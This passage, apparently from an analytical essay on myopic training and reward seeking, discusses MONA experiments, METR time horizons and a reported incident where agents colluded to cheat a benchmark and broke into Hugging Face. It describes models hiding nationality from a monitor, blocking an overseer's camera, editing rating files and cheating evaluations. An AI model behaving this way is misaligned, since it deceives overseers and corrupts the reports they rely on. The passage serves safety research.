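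Trivial tests are also correct, so it is less obvious why the short-sighted models did not write them too. When Daniel Filan asked about this on the AXRP podcast, the MONA researcher David Lindner said that the rating model probably favoured thorough tests a little, despite its instructions, and that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He regards the rater as a fair stand-in for a person who judges imperfectly but finds it odd when every test is the same. MONA thus needs an overseer who at least slightly prefers the honest first step. Without that preference, training would favour neither kind of test, and the result would depend on what the model already tends to write.

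In the second environment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalizes any hint of nationality. The researchers generated the data so that the correct answer matches the applicant's nationality every time and their cash flow 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so the best average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

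Ordinary training pushed the model above that level while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002. The model had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it presented the same figures as a warning. Changing nationalities greatly lowered the scores of the ordinary models but made almost no difference to the models trained with MONA, whose scores settled at about the best possible without knowing the nationality.

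### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, comes closest to a seizure of the reward channel. An agent has up to 50 steps to move around a 4×4 grid that contains two boxes and a hole in one corner. Pushing a box into the hole gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives −0.01. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors it and ends the episode as soon as it detects a box going in. The camera's line of sight runs along the bottom row, and the agent can block it with one box, push the other box into the hole undetected, and then push in the first.

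Suppose that the honest plan, sinking one box, takes 6 steps and the full trick takes 20, with its first box going in at step 14. The honest plan is then worth 0.95 and the trick 1.82. A planner that looks fewer than 6 steps ahead sees no reward, so it has no reason to do anything useful. One that looks 6 to 19 steps ahead sinks a single box, and one that looks 20 or more steps ahead blocks the camera. A safe and useful horizon must therefore be at least as long as the honest plan but shorter than the trick, and a developer who does not know the trick cannot know where that range ends.

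Farquhar and colleagues measured this by computing the agent's best policy for different optimization horizons, from 1 step to the full 50. They based the approval on how valuable each state would be to an ideal agent that sinks one box and stops, then added random noise to imitate a less competent overseer.

| Approval | Horizon of 1 step | Longer horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Sinks one box, as intended | Blocks the camera once the horizon is long enough |
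| Noisy | Does the intended task less consistently | A middle range still gives good results without hacking |
| None | Usually fails at the task | Needs a longer horizon to learn the task, then begins to hack |

The agent's competence therefore comes mostly from approval, while the short horizon is the main reason it doesn't block the camera. Very noisy approval was worse for safety than none. In a variant with boxes that only partly block the view, the agent needed one, two or three of them to hide the hole. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it learned to do this.

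The researchers also trained neural networks with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, and MONA produced the intended behaviour. With ordinary training, two of three runs learned to block the camera, and the third had a much lower measured reward. A developer who kept the highest-scoring of these three agents would therefore keep one that blocks the camera. A developer who used MONA but tuned its settings by total measured reward would face the same problem, because such tuning adds the outer layer of selection that undid myopic training in the cooperation test. The MONA experiments did not examine this case.

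MONA could work either by keeping the agent from trying the camera-blocking trick or by not reinforcing the trick when it occurs. To tell these apart, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, it unlearned the trick in roughly the time an untrained agent needed to learn the honest behaviour, so MONA can work even on an agent that has already discovered the trick.

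### Replacing the perfect overseer with a learned one

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a calculation that had the right behaviour built in. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) asked what happens when a program has to learn the approval from data. He first checked the original comparison against the original team's released data. The agent with ordinary training blocked the camera 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent blocked the camera 0% of the time and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath did not repeat these neural-network runs from scratch, so he confirmed what the data contains but did not independently replicate the result.

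His learned overseer consists of two simple classifiers trained on sampled runs. One estimates the probability that an action leads to the intended outcome, and the other estimates the probability that it leads to a hack. Approval is the first estimate minus the second. In his best run, the agent never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

That could mean that learned approval is safe but weak, though more likely the agent had hardly learned anything. The run lasted 1,536 steps, about 30 full-length episodes, compared with roughly a million steps in the original experiments. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Hacking did not return under any learned overseer he tried, but his longest runs had 3,072 steps and he ran most settings only once. The 11.9% is therefore poor evidence of how much learned approval hurts performance, and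 the zero is poor evidence that it is safe.

The classifiers also depend on someone being able to recognize and label hacked runs. MONA is intended for cases where the overseer cannot do this, so a longer version of the experiment would still leave out the hardest part of the problem.

### When approval follows the outcome

Hacking returned in one of the original experiments. For the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion of each summary with a test of its results. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and decided on the loan, and the score for that decision served as the approval. The model writing the summaries soon learned to signal nationality through their tone again, and the frozen copy responded to the signal. Training still covered only one step, but the approval for that step now included the later reward.

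The researchers list six ways to produce approval, in roughly falling order of safety:

| How the overseer arrives at approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how it would finish the task itself after this action | Rejects good plans that it could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Rejects good plans whose point it cannot see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders foresee a high reward without saying that it comes from a hack |
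| Finishes the task itself, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | The agent nudges the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator pays |
| Lets the agent finish in reality | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases. It lets the agent find plans the overseer would not have thought of, as long as the overseer can see why each step helps.

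An overseer who judges each step only by predicting its results can still reward a manipulative plan. Filan raised an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo about a system that writes a book. If the overseer imagines the book a paragraph will lead to and likes it, perhaps because its propaganda has persuaded him, he approves the paragraph and so rewards the plan's first step. Lindner agreed that such a policy could score best under MONA, but argued that training is unlikely to arrive at it, because the early steps of such plans usually look odd to people and earn less approval than ordinary steps.

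Filan replied with the example of a chemist's assistant that stumbles on a slightly intoxicating compound. The overseer foresees that he will feel good and approve of the result later, so he approves now, and each slightly stronger compound earns a little more approval. This can happen without any scheming by the assistant, as long as the overseer predicts his future approval without asking where it comes from. Lindner's only answer was that the problem depends on how often such a path exists.

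Filan and Lindner agreed that the danger lies with an overseer who can predict that a step will bring high reward but not how. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to favour the step, and one who sees exactly how it will come about can reject it. Suppose an employee notices in the company's statistics that assistants with administrator access get better ratings, and so approves every request for access. If some of those assistants got their ratings by editing the file, the employee is unknowingly rewarding preparation for a seizure. Filan gave the more general case of an action that sets another optimizer to work, such as a program or a firm, which the overseer can expect to meet its target without knowing how. Lindner thought that overseers in this middle position would be rare, but he accepted the prediction market as an example and said he had no general recipe for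 avoiding the problem.

### Hacks that fit into one step

MONA does not prevent a hack that earns its reward within a single step. If the assistant can edit the rating file in one step and receive a reward of 1 instead of the 0.5 a letter would have earned, it learns to edit the file. If the overseer's approval is stored in the same place, the assistant can raise that too. The coding experiment contained a smaller hack of this kind, a program that lists every test input and prints the expected output for each. Flattery in a single reply is another example.

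A more capable agent could manipulate the overseer directly. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that an agent trained on approval has an incentive to alter the brain chemistry of the person who approves. One proposed remedy, decoupled approval, has the overseer judge actions from a state of mind that the actions have not affected. But the overseer must learn something about an action to judge it, and learning it changes the overseer's state of mind. The essay concludes that perfect decoupling is impossible and that telling the overseer less makes the agent less useful.

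Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step hacks are easier to find and fix. In the coding task, a small penalty on long programs was enough to discourage lists of answers. Lindner added that an agent has fewer strategies in one step than in ten, and less chance to move into situations that people do not understand. This seems right for a fixed kind of step, but the argument weakens as the agent becomes able to do more in each one. The researchers advise keeping the step safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm, and admit that this may be a severe restriction, of unknown size, for a strongly superhuman system.

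A short horizon also doesn't stop an agent from accumulating access through many small gains, as Holtman's agent did when it reached ten levels. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent can set up a long hack by accident if the set-up is rewarded in its own right. They think this is much less dangerous than deliberately searching for a hack, because few outcomes that look good but are bad can be reached by steps that each look worthwhile. But such a path is easy to imagine in an office where access makes the assistant better at its job.

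### What the short-sighted learner gives up

An agent trained with MONA will not learn strategies that its overseer cannot appreciate, even excellent ones. The researchers give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a mistake to expert players at first but turned out to be brilliant. They expect that MONA would have been very unlikely to produce it.

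Filan, who follows computer Go, was less pessimistic. Lee thought hard about the move when he saw it, and the commentators found it unusual but did not dismiss it. Some openings introduced by Go programs were harder for people to understand, but in Filan's experience, looking about ten moves ahead was often enough, in games that last around 200. He suggested training a Go program with MONA, with a program as strong as a good amateur giving the approval, to see how far the student surpasses its overseer. Lindner liked the idea but did not expect DeepMind to pay for it. He is optimistic because he thinks judging is easier than inventing. He often recognizes a student's research proposal as a great idea that he would not have had himself.

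How much MONA hurts performance therefore depends on whether the measured reward is right. In Go it is, so restricting the search for high scores can only hurt. In the coding task the measured reward was wrong, and the models that scored lower on it wrote better programs. Farquhar and colleagues want MONA ready for systems whose failures people can no longer detect. They do not recommend it for current systems, which they think people can still monitor and correct. They also warn that training against a weak monitor in the meantime teaches a system to evade it, as the loan experiment showed.

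Developers can also compromise by setting an optimization horizon of M steps. The agent then counts the rewards of the next M steps in full and relies on approval for everything after that. Longer horizons usually give a more capable agent, though the paper includes a three-step problem in which an agent that looks two steps ahead gets a total reward of −91 and one that looks one step ahead gets 91. A company that raised M for its assistant would probably see the ratings improve, but the ratings wouldn't show whether the improvement came from the letters or from the file. Only an improvement from the letters would be a reason to raise M further.

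## Language-model agents on tasks that last hours

Developers usually train language-model agents at the long end of that scale, so that every action gets credit for the result of the whole task. In such an agent, a language model writes a command, and another program runs it and returns the output to the model, which decides what to do next. This loop sometimes runs for hundreds of steps. In this form, the office assistant would get an instruction such as "prepare the quarterly accounts", work on it for hours and receive one score for the result.

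### One score at the end

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen describes a single reward at the end of the episode as standard practice for language models. In the simplest algorithms, training strengthens each action in proportion to its return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. If the only reward arrives at the end and the discount factor γ is 1, every action's return is the final score.

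Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, has the model attempt the same problem several times. It then makes every action in the above-average attempts more likely and every action in the below-average ones less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it in 2025 to train its reasoning model R1 on problems whose final answers a program could check.

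Developers have a good reason to leave out the discount. With γ = 0.99 and a run of 500 steps, the first step would get less than 1% of the credit for the result, and the model would learn very little about how to begin. Even without a discount, credit is only approximately equal across steps. Many algorithms cap how far one update can change an action's probability, and Mallen notes that these caps can give the actions in a run slightly different incentives.

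### Preparation that costs nothing

In the terms of the break-even formula, one score at the end makes preparation free, because no earlier step earns anything.

Suppose a run may last T steps and honest work passes with probability p. An unsanctioned route, meaning any way to get the same score that the company has not permitted, takes k steps and succeeds with probability q. The honest route is worth p, and the unsanctioned route is worth q if k is at most T and nothing otherwise. The assistant therefore does better by the unsanctioned route whenever the route fits into the run and q is greater than p. With a rating at every step, the assistant accepted only plans shorter than 0.44T, but here it will accept one that takes the whole run.

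The assistant can often try both routes. If it can tell that its honest attempt has failed and it has enough steps left, it can then try the other route, which raises its chance of a good score from p to p + (1−p)q. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the chance rises from 40% to 46%. So even an unlikely route is worth trying as a last resort, and whether q is larger than p determines only which route the assistant tries first.

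If the lowest possible score is 0, an assistant that the staff catch taking an unsanctioned route scores the same as one whose accounts don't add up. Suppose honest work passes 40% of the time, the unsanctioned route succeeds 70% of the time, and the staff catch the assistant in another 20% of cases. Honest work then has the higher expected score only if the penalty for getting caught is more than 1.5 times the reward for success.

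Infosecurity Magazine, a trade publication, lists conditions under which agents are likely to cheat in this way, and most correspond to a term in this comparison. One is a difficult or impossible task, which makes p low. Another is access to a wide range of tools, which raises q. The list also includes scoring that counts only the final answer and leaves out any harm to others. If the task is impossible, p is zero, and any route with some chance of working is better than an honest attempt.

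A single capped score removes one motive for seizing the reward channel, because the assistant can get no more than good accounts would have earned. It gains nothing from years of perfect ratings, so it has no reason to take over the building's computers unless that would make the score more certain than changing one file would.

If developers did discount, they would again penalize longer routes. An unsanctioned route that takes m more steps than honest work is better only if m is below ln(q/p)/ln(1/γ). With q = 0.6 and p = 0.4, it is better if it takes up to 40 extra steps at γ = 0.99, or up to 405 at γ = 0.999. MONA instead avoids the problem by preventing the final score from influencing earlier actions.

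How long a plan may take also depends on what counts as one episode. Mallen defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which need not match a single transcript. If the company has the assistant check its own accounts for errors and scores the check separately, the check is a separate episode. If it gives one score for a week's work by ten copies of the assistant, the episode lasts the whole week, and a plan may take that long.

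### Getting through a long chain of steps

An agent with no discount and a long episode can still fail because it makes mistakes. If every step has to succeed and mistakes are independent, the chance of completing a plan is the reliability per step raised to the power of the number of steps:

| Reliability per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
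| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

A 1% risk of ruining the plan at each step lowers its expected score exactly as a discount factor of 0.99 would. Developers choose the discount factor, but they work constantly to raise reliability because every long task depends on it.

Low reliability favours short routes, and the shortest route may be an unsanctioned one. Suppose an assistant needs 200 steps to do a set of accounts properly, while a shortcut takes 50 steps but works only half the time even if the assistant makes no mistakes. At 99% reliability per step, doing the accounts properly succeeds 13% of the time and the shortcut 30%. At 99.9%, the figures are 82% and 48%, so the more reliable assistant in this example has less reason to cheat.

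The effect reverses for tasks that remain hard for other reasons. If the accounts require judgement that the assistant lacks, its chance of succeeding honestly might stay at 30% however carefully it works. A 1,000-step plan to control the score almost never succeeds at 99% reliability per step, but at 99.9% it succeeds 37% of the time and becomes the better option.

As with outside surprises, mistakes matter less if the agent can recover. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten errors does about as well as one that errs on 0.1%. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the single steps. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its measurements are the best-known evidence on how fast agents' ability to complete long tasks is changing.

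### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. It times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

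METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 2-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do whatever a professional does in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained, a program can check the results, and the people who set the times had little background knowledge of each task, like new employees.

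| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| o3 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | above 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR attributed the gains mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the earlier margins of error.

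*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the latest measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives Astra's time horizon and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, both from a report in The Information. At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, from 40 hours to roughly 400. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would reach about 130 hours.

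A rough conversion relates these horizons to the table of chains. If an hour of expert work corresponds to 50 steps by the agent, a model with a 2-hour horizon makes a fatal error on about 0.7% of steps, and one with a 40-hour horizon on about 0.035%. A plan with a 50% chance of success with the older model would have a 97% chance with the newer one.

Tasks of the same length are not all equally hard. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a 2-hour horizon may therefore be almost certain to complete some 2-hour plans for seizing its reward and incapable of others, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the horizon alone.

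### Why METR distrusts its recent figures

In May 2026, METR labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. The November update added much longer tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol has three figures because of a different problem, cheating. METR (2026) evaluated the model in June and found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

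Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The comparison of p and q predicts this, since honest work is least likely to succeed on the longest tasks. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is a crude indication of how much further the model gets when any route to the score counts, although 270 hours is far outside the range that the tasks can measure. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

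METR does not report a horizon for 99% reliability, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. For reward seizure, the length at which a plan succeeds 1% of the time also matters. In the simple chain model, such a plan is about 6.6 times as long as one that succeeds half the time. If 700 agents each tried the longer plan independently, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Real attempts are not independent, because the staff may respond to the first failure and some plans contain a step that no copy of the model can do.

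### Benchmarks and real work

Horizons measured on real work are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models.

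In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam concludes from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do, and that the gap is widening. Benchmarks favour tasks whose results a program can check, while real work is messier. METR partly agrees. Its November update included tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

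In a plan to seize reward, the assistant can check whether the file now contains a perfect score and whether a password works, so its benchmark horizon is probably a fair guide to those parts. It gets no immediate feedback on whether an employee has become suspicious, so its shorter horizon for real work is more relevant there. A plan that an agent can finish before anyone looks needs much less judgement than one that depends on deceiving people for weeks.

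### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour, using about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings for 7 to 13 July.

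About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate environments, used an unsanctioned channel to help each other cheat. Within four hours they had a general way to obtain answers. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept those answers, because they mistakenly believed it would reject any that they had clearly obtained by cheating. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and about 700 agents joined it. In their written reasoning, agents most often said they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared infrastructure and credentials.

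The agents were thus trying to reach the benchmark's reward channel, and Hugging Face was a means to it. Their effort also fits the calculation for a single final score, in which delay does not reduce the reward, so days of preparation are worthwhile if they raise the chance that the score will count. The length of an individual run did not limit the effort either, because one agent passed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget, and all the agents could use what any one of them learned.

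Some agents deliberately ended their runs early to gather information for the others, which doesn't fit an agent that cares only about its own score. An agent that already expected disqualification would lose little by doing this, but it would gain nothing unless it gave some weight to the others' success.

The investigators studied only one week of activity, although OpenAI has said that agents were using such channels during training from May onwards. An internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. The investigators did not see OpenAI's August report before its publication and did not check its claims. They found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, which suggests that the agents were trying to pass the benchmark and not to act more widely against the company.

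The agents may have wanted to solve the task in some loose sense, with the score determining what counts as solved, rather than wanting reward as such. The definition of a reward-seeking model on OpenAI's alignment blog covers both cases. Such a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards, either because it values approval itself or because approval serves another goal. In November 2026, Redwood Research published work by Mallen, Aghyad Deeb and Ryan Greenblatt, who conclude that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to cheat because cheating increases their score.

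### Goals that reach past the episode

Researchers dispute whether trained models care only about the current episode. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out much of the debate in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He defines the episode as the period over which training actively pushes the model to do well. This period may differ from what developers call an episode, as it did in the cooperation test, where selection among learners made a later reward matter again even though the training algorithm ignored it.

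Carlsmith describes two ways for a model to acquire a longer-term goal. Training might first teach the assistant to care about orderly accounts, with no time limit, and the assistant may later realize that high scores keep developers from changing that goal. Alternatively, training may produce the long-term goal because it improves scores, since many long-term goals lead to good performance, as the reply to Barak and Edelman argues.

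Mallen's main counterargument concerns the extra reasoning. A model with a distant goal has to work out, task after task, that a high score serves the goal. A model that simply wants the score skips that step and behaves the same during training. Mallen expects reasoning that never changes behaviour to wither, which would leave a model that wants something close to the score itself. He calls such models fitness-seekers and describes three main types:

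| What the model wants | How far ahead it cares |
|---|---|
| A high return on its current action | The rewards that training credits to that action |
| A high reward on the current episode | The end of the episode |
| To be the model that developers deploy | Through deployment, even at the cost of reward |

With a single undiscounted score, a model that cares only about its current action behaves exactly like one that cares about the whole episode, so training doesn't favor one over the other, though they might act differently later. Mallen thinks it nearly impossible to take over the world with a single action, and a model that cares only about its current action has no direct interest in helping the next one. He doesn't rely on this argument, because whichever action finally controlled the reward could reward the earlier ones while giving up almost nothing.

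The danger from a model that cares about the episode depends on how long it believes the episode is. If it expects a score after writing one small program, it has no time to disempower anyone. If it regards its whole deployment as one episode, taking control becomes a plausible way to secure the score. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from 2026, Mallen suggests giving such models smaller tasks, though he expects this to make them collaborate less well on large projects. A company that asks such a model to "improve our finances this year" would lengthen the model's horizon just by phrasing the request that way.

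Mallen also doubts that a short horizon would last. A model may have a weak long-term goal alongside its wish for a high score, and even a weak goal can change its behaviour. Suppose the assistant gives payoffs next year a weight of 0.001, compared with 1 for today's score. It will refuse to lower its chance of a perfect score today by one percentage point unless the later payoff is worth more than ten perfect scores. But if two ways of doing the accounts are equally likely to pass, it will choose the one with the better later payoff. Mallen expects long-term goals to spread more readily when an agent reflects on its goals or shares notes with other copies, because wanting a high score today gives an agent no reason to preserve that goal.

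### Rewards that someone might pay later

Mallen also considers rewards that arrive after the episode. Whoever controls the computers in the future could retrieve the record of an old run and retrain the model on it with a new score. A person or AI system seeking power could promise to do this for agents that helped. A model that cares about the reward for its present action might take such a promise into account, however distant the reward, because it would still be for that action. The same problem arose for Boxed Myopic AI, because someone could alter ratings in memory after the episode.

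Suppose the assistant's accounts have a 40% chance of passing, and helping a rival would lower this to 35%. The assistant gains by helping if it thinks the rival is more than about 8% likely to re-score the run as perfect later. The developers can threaten the opposite, since they can find the run and re-score it to zero.

Mallen believes the rival may not need to communicate with the agent. Rewarding past helpers would take so few resources that an agent could expect whoever ends up in power to do it. The agent might also suspect that it is in a simulation run by a future AI system to reward such help, a possibility Carlsmith also raises. Mallen calls the idea plausible but quite uncertain. As far as anyone has shown, training has never rewarded a model for guessing who will hold power in ten years, so it has had no direct chance to reinforce such reasoning. The argument only works if the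 model extends its idea of reward to a situation it has never encountered.

His remedies aim to change what the model expects. Developers can give the model most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate, which leaves a rival less to offer. They can delete the records of the monitoring runs that check other agents, so that nobody can reward those runs later. They can also train copies of the model in situations that look identical, using reward functions designed by different people, and deploy only the copy trained with their own function.

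### What language models choose when they have to wait

All of this depends on how a model weighs a reward now against a reward later. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by having language models choose between a sum of money immediately and a larger sum after a delay. From the choices, they calculated how much each delay reduced the money's value to the model. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o fit a hyperbolic curve much better than a constant discount factor.

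The shape of the discount curve matters most for rewards promised far in the future. If a model discounts hyperbolically with κ = 0.1 per month, a payment in five years keeps 14% of its value. Under exponential discounting with the same one-month discount, it keeps 0.3%. A model with the hyperbolic curve would therefore give an offer of distant reward much more weight than its one-month discount suggests.

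But these questions were about money, and people also discount hyperbolically, so the model may be repeating a pattern from human writing. Its choices do not show how it would trade the score for its current task against something it wants next year. An agent that gives patient answers about money could still cheat today if only today's score affects what it does.

Mallen's "honest tests" come closer to the right measurement. Developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own weights and training in an isolated computer, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model can expect that they won't deploy it if it does. A model that cares only about the current episode should accept, while one that wants to be deployed or has plans for later should decline. The test can therefore detect short-horizon reward seekers but miss those with longer-term plans.

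A model may decline the offer because it doesn't believe it, which looks the same as declining out of patience. Mallen is more concerned that developers who discard or retrain every model that accepts will select for models that decline, including those whose horizon extends past the test. The same selection happens whenever developers train against the crude attempts to seize reward that they notice. A company that kept replacing assistants caught editing the rating file could end up with one that leaves the file alone until nobody can replace it.
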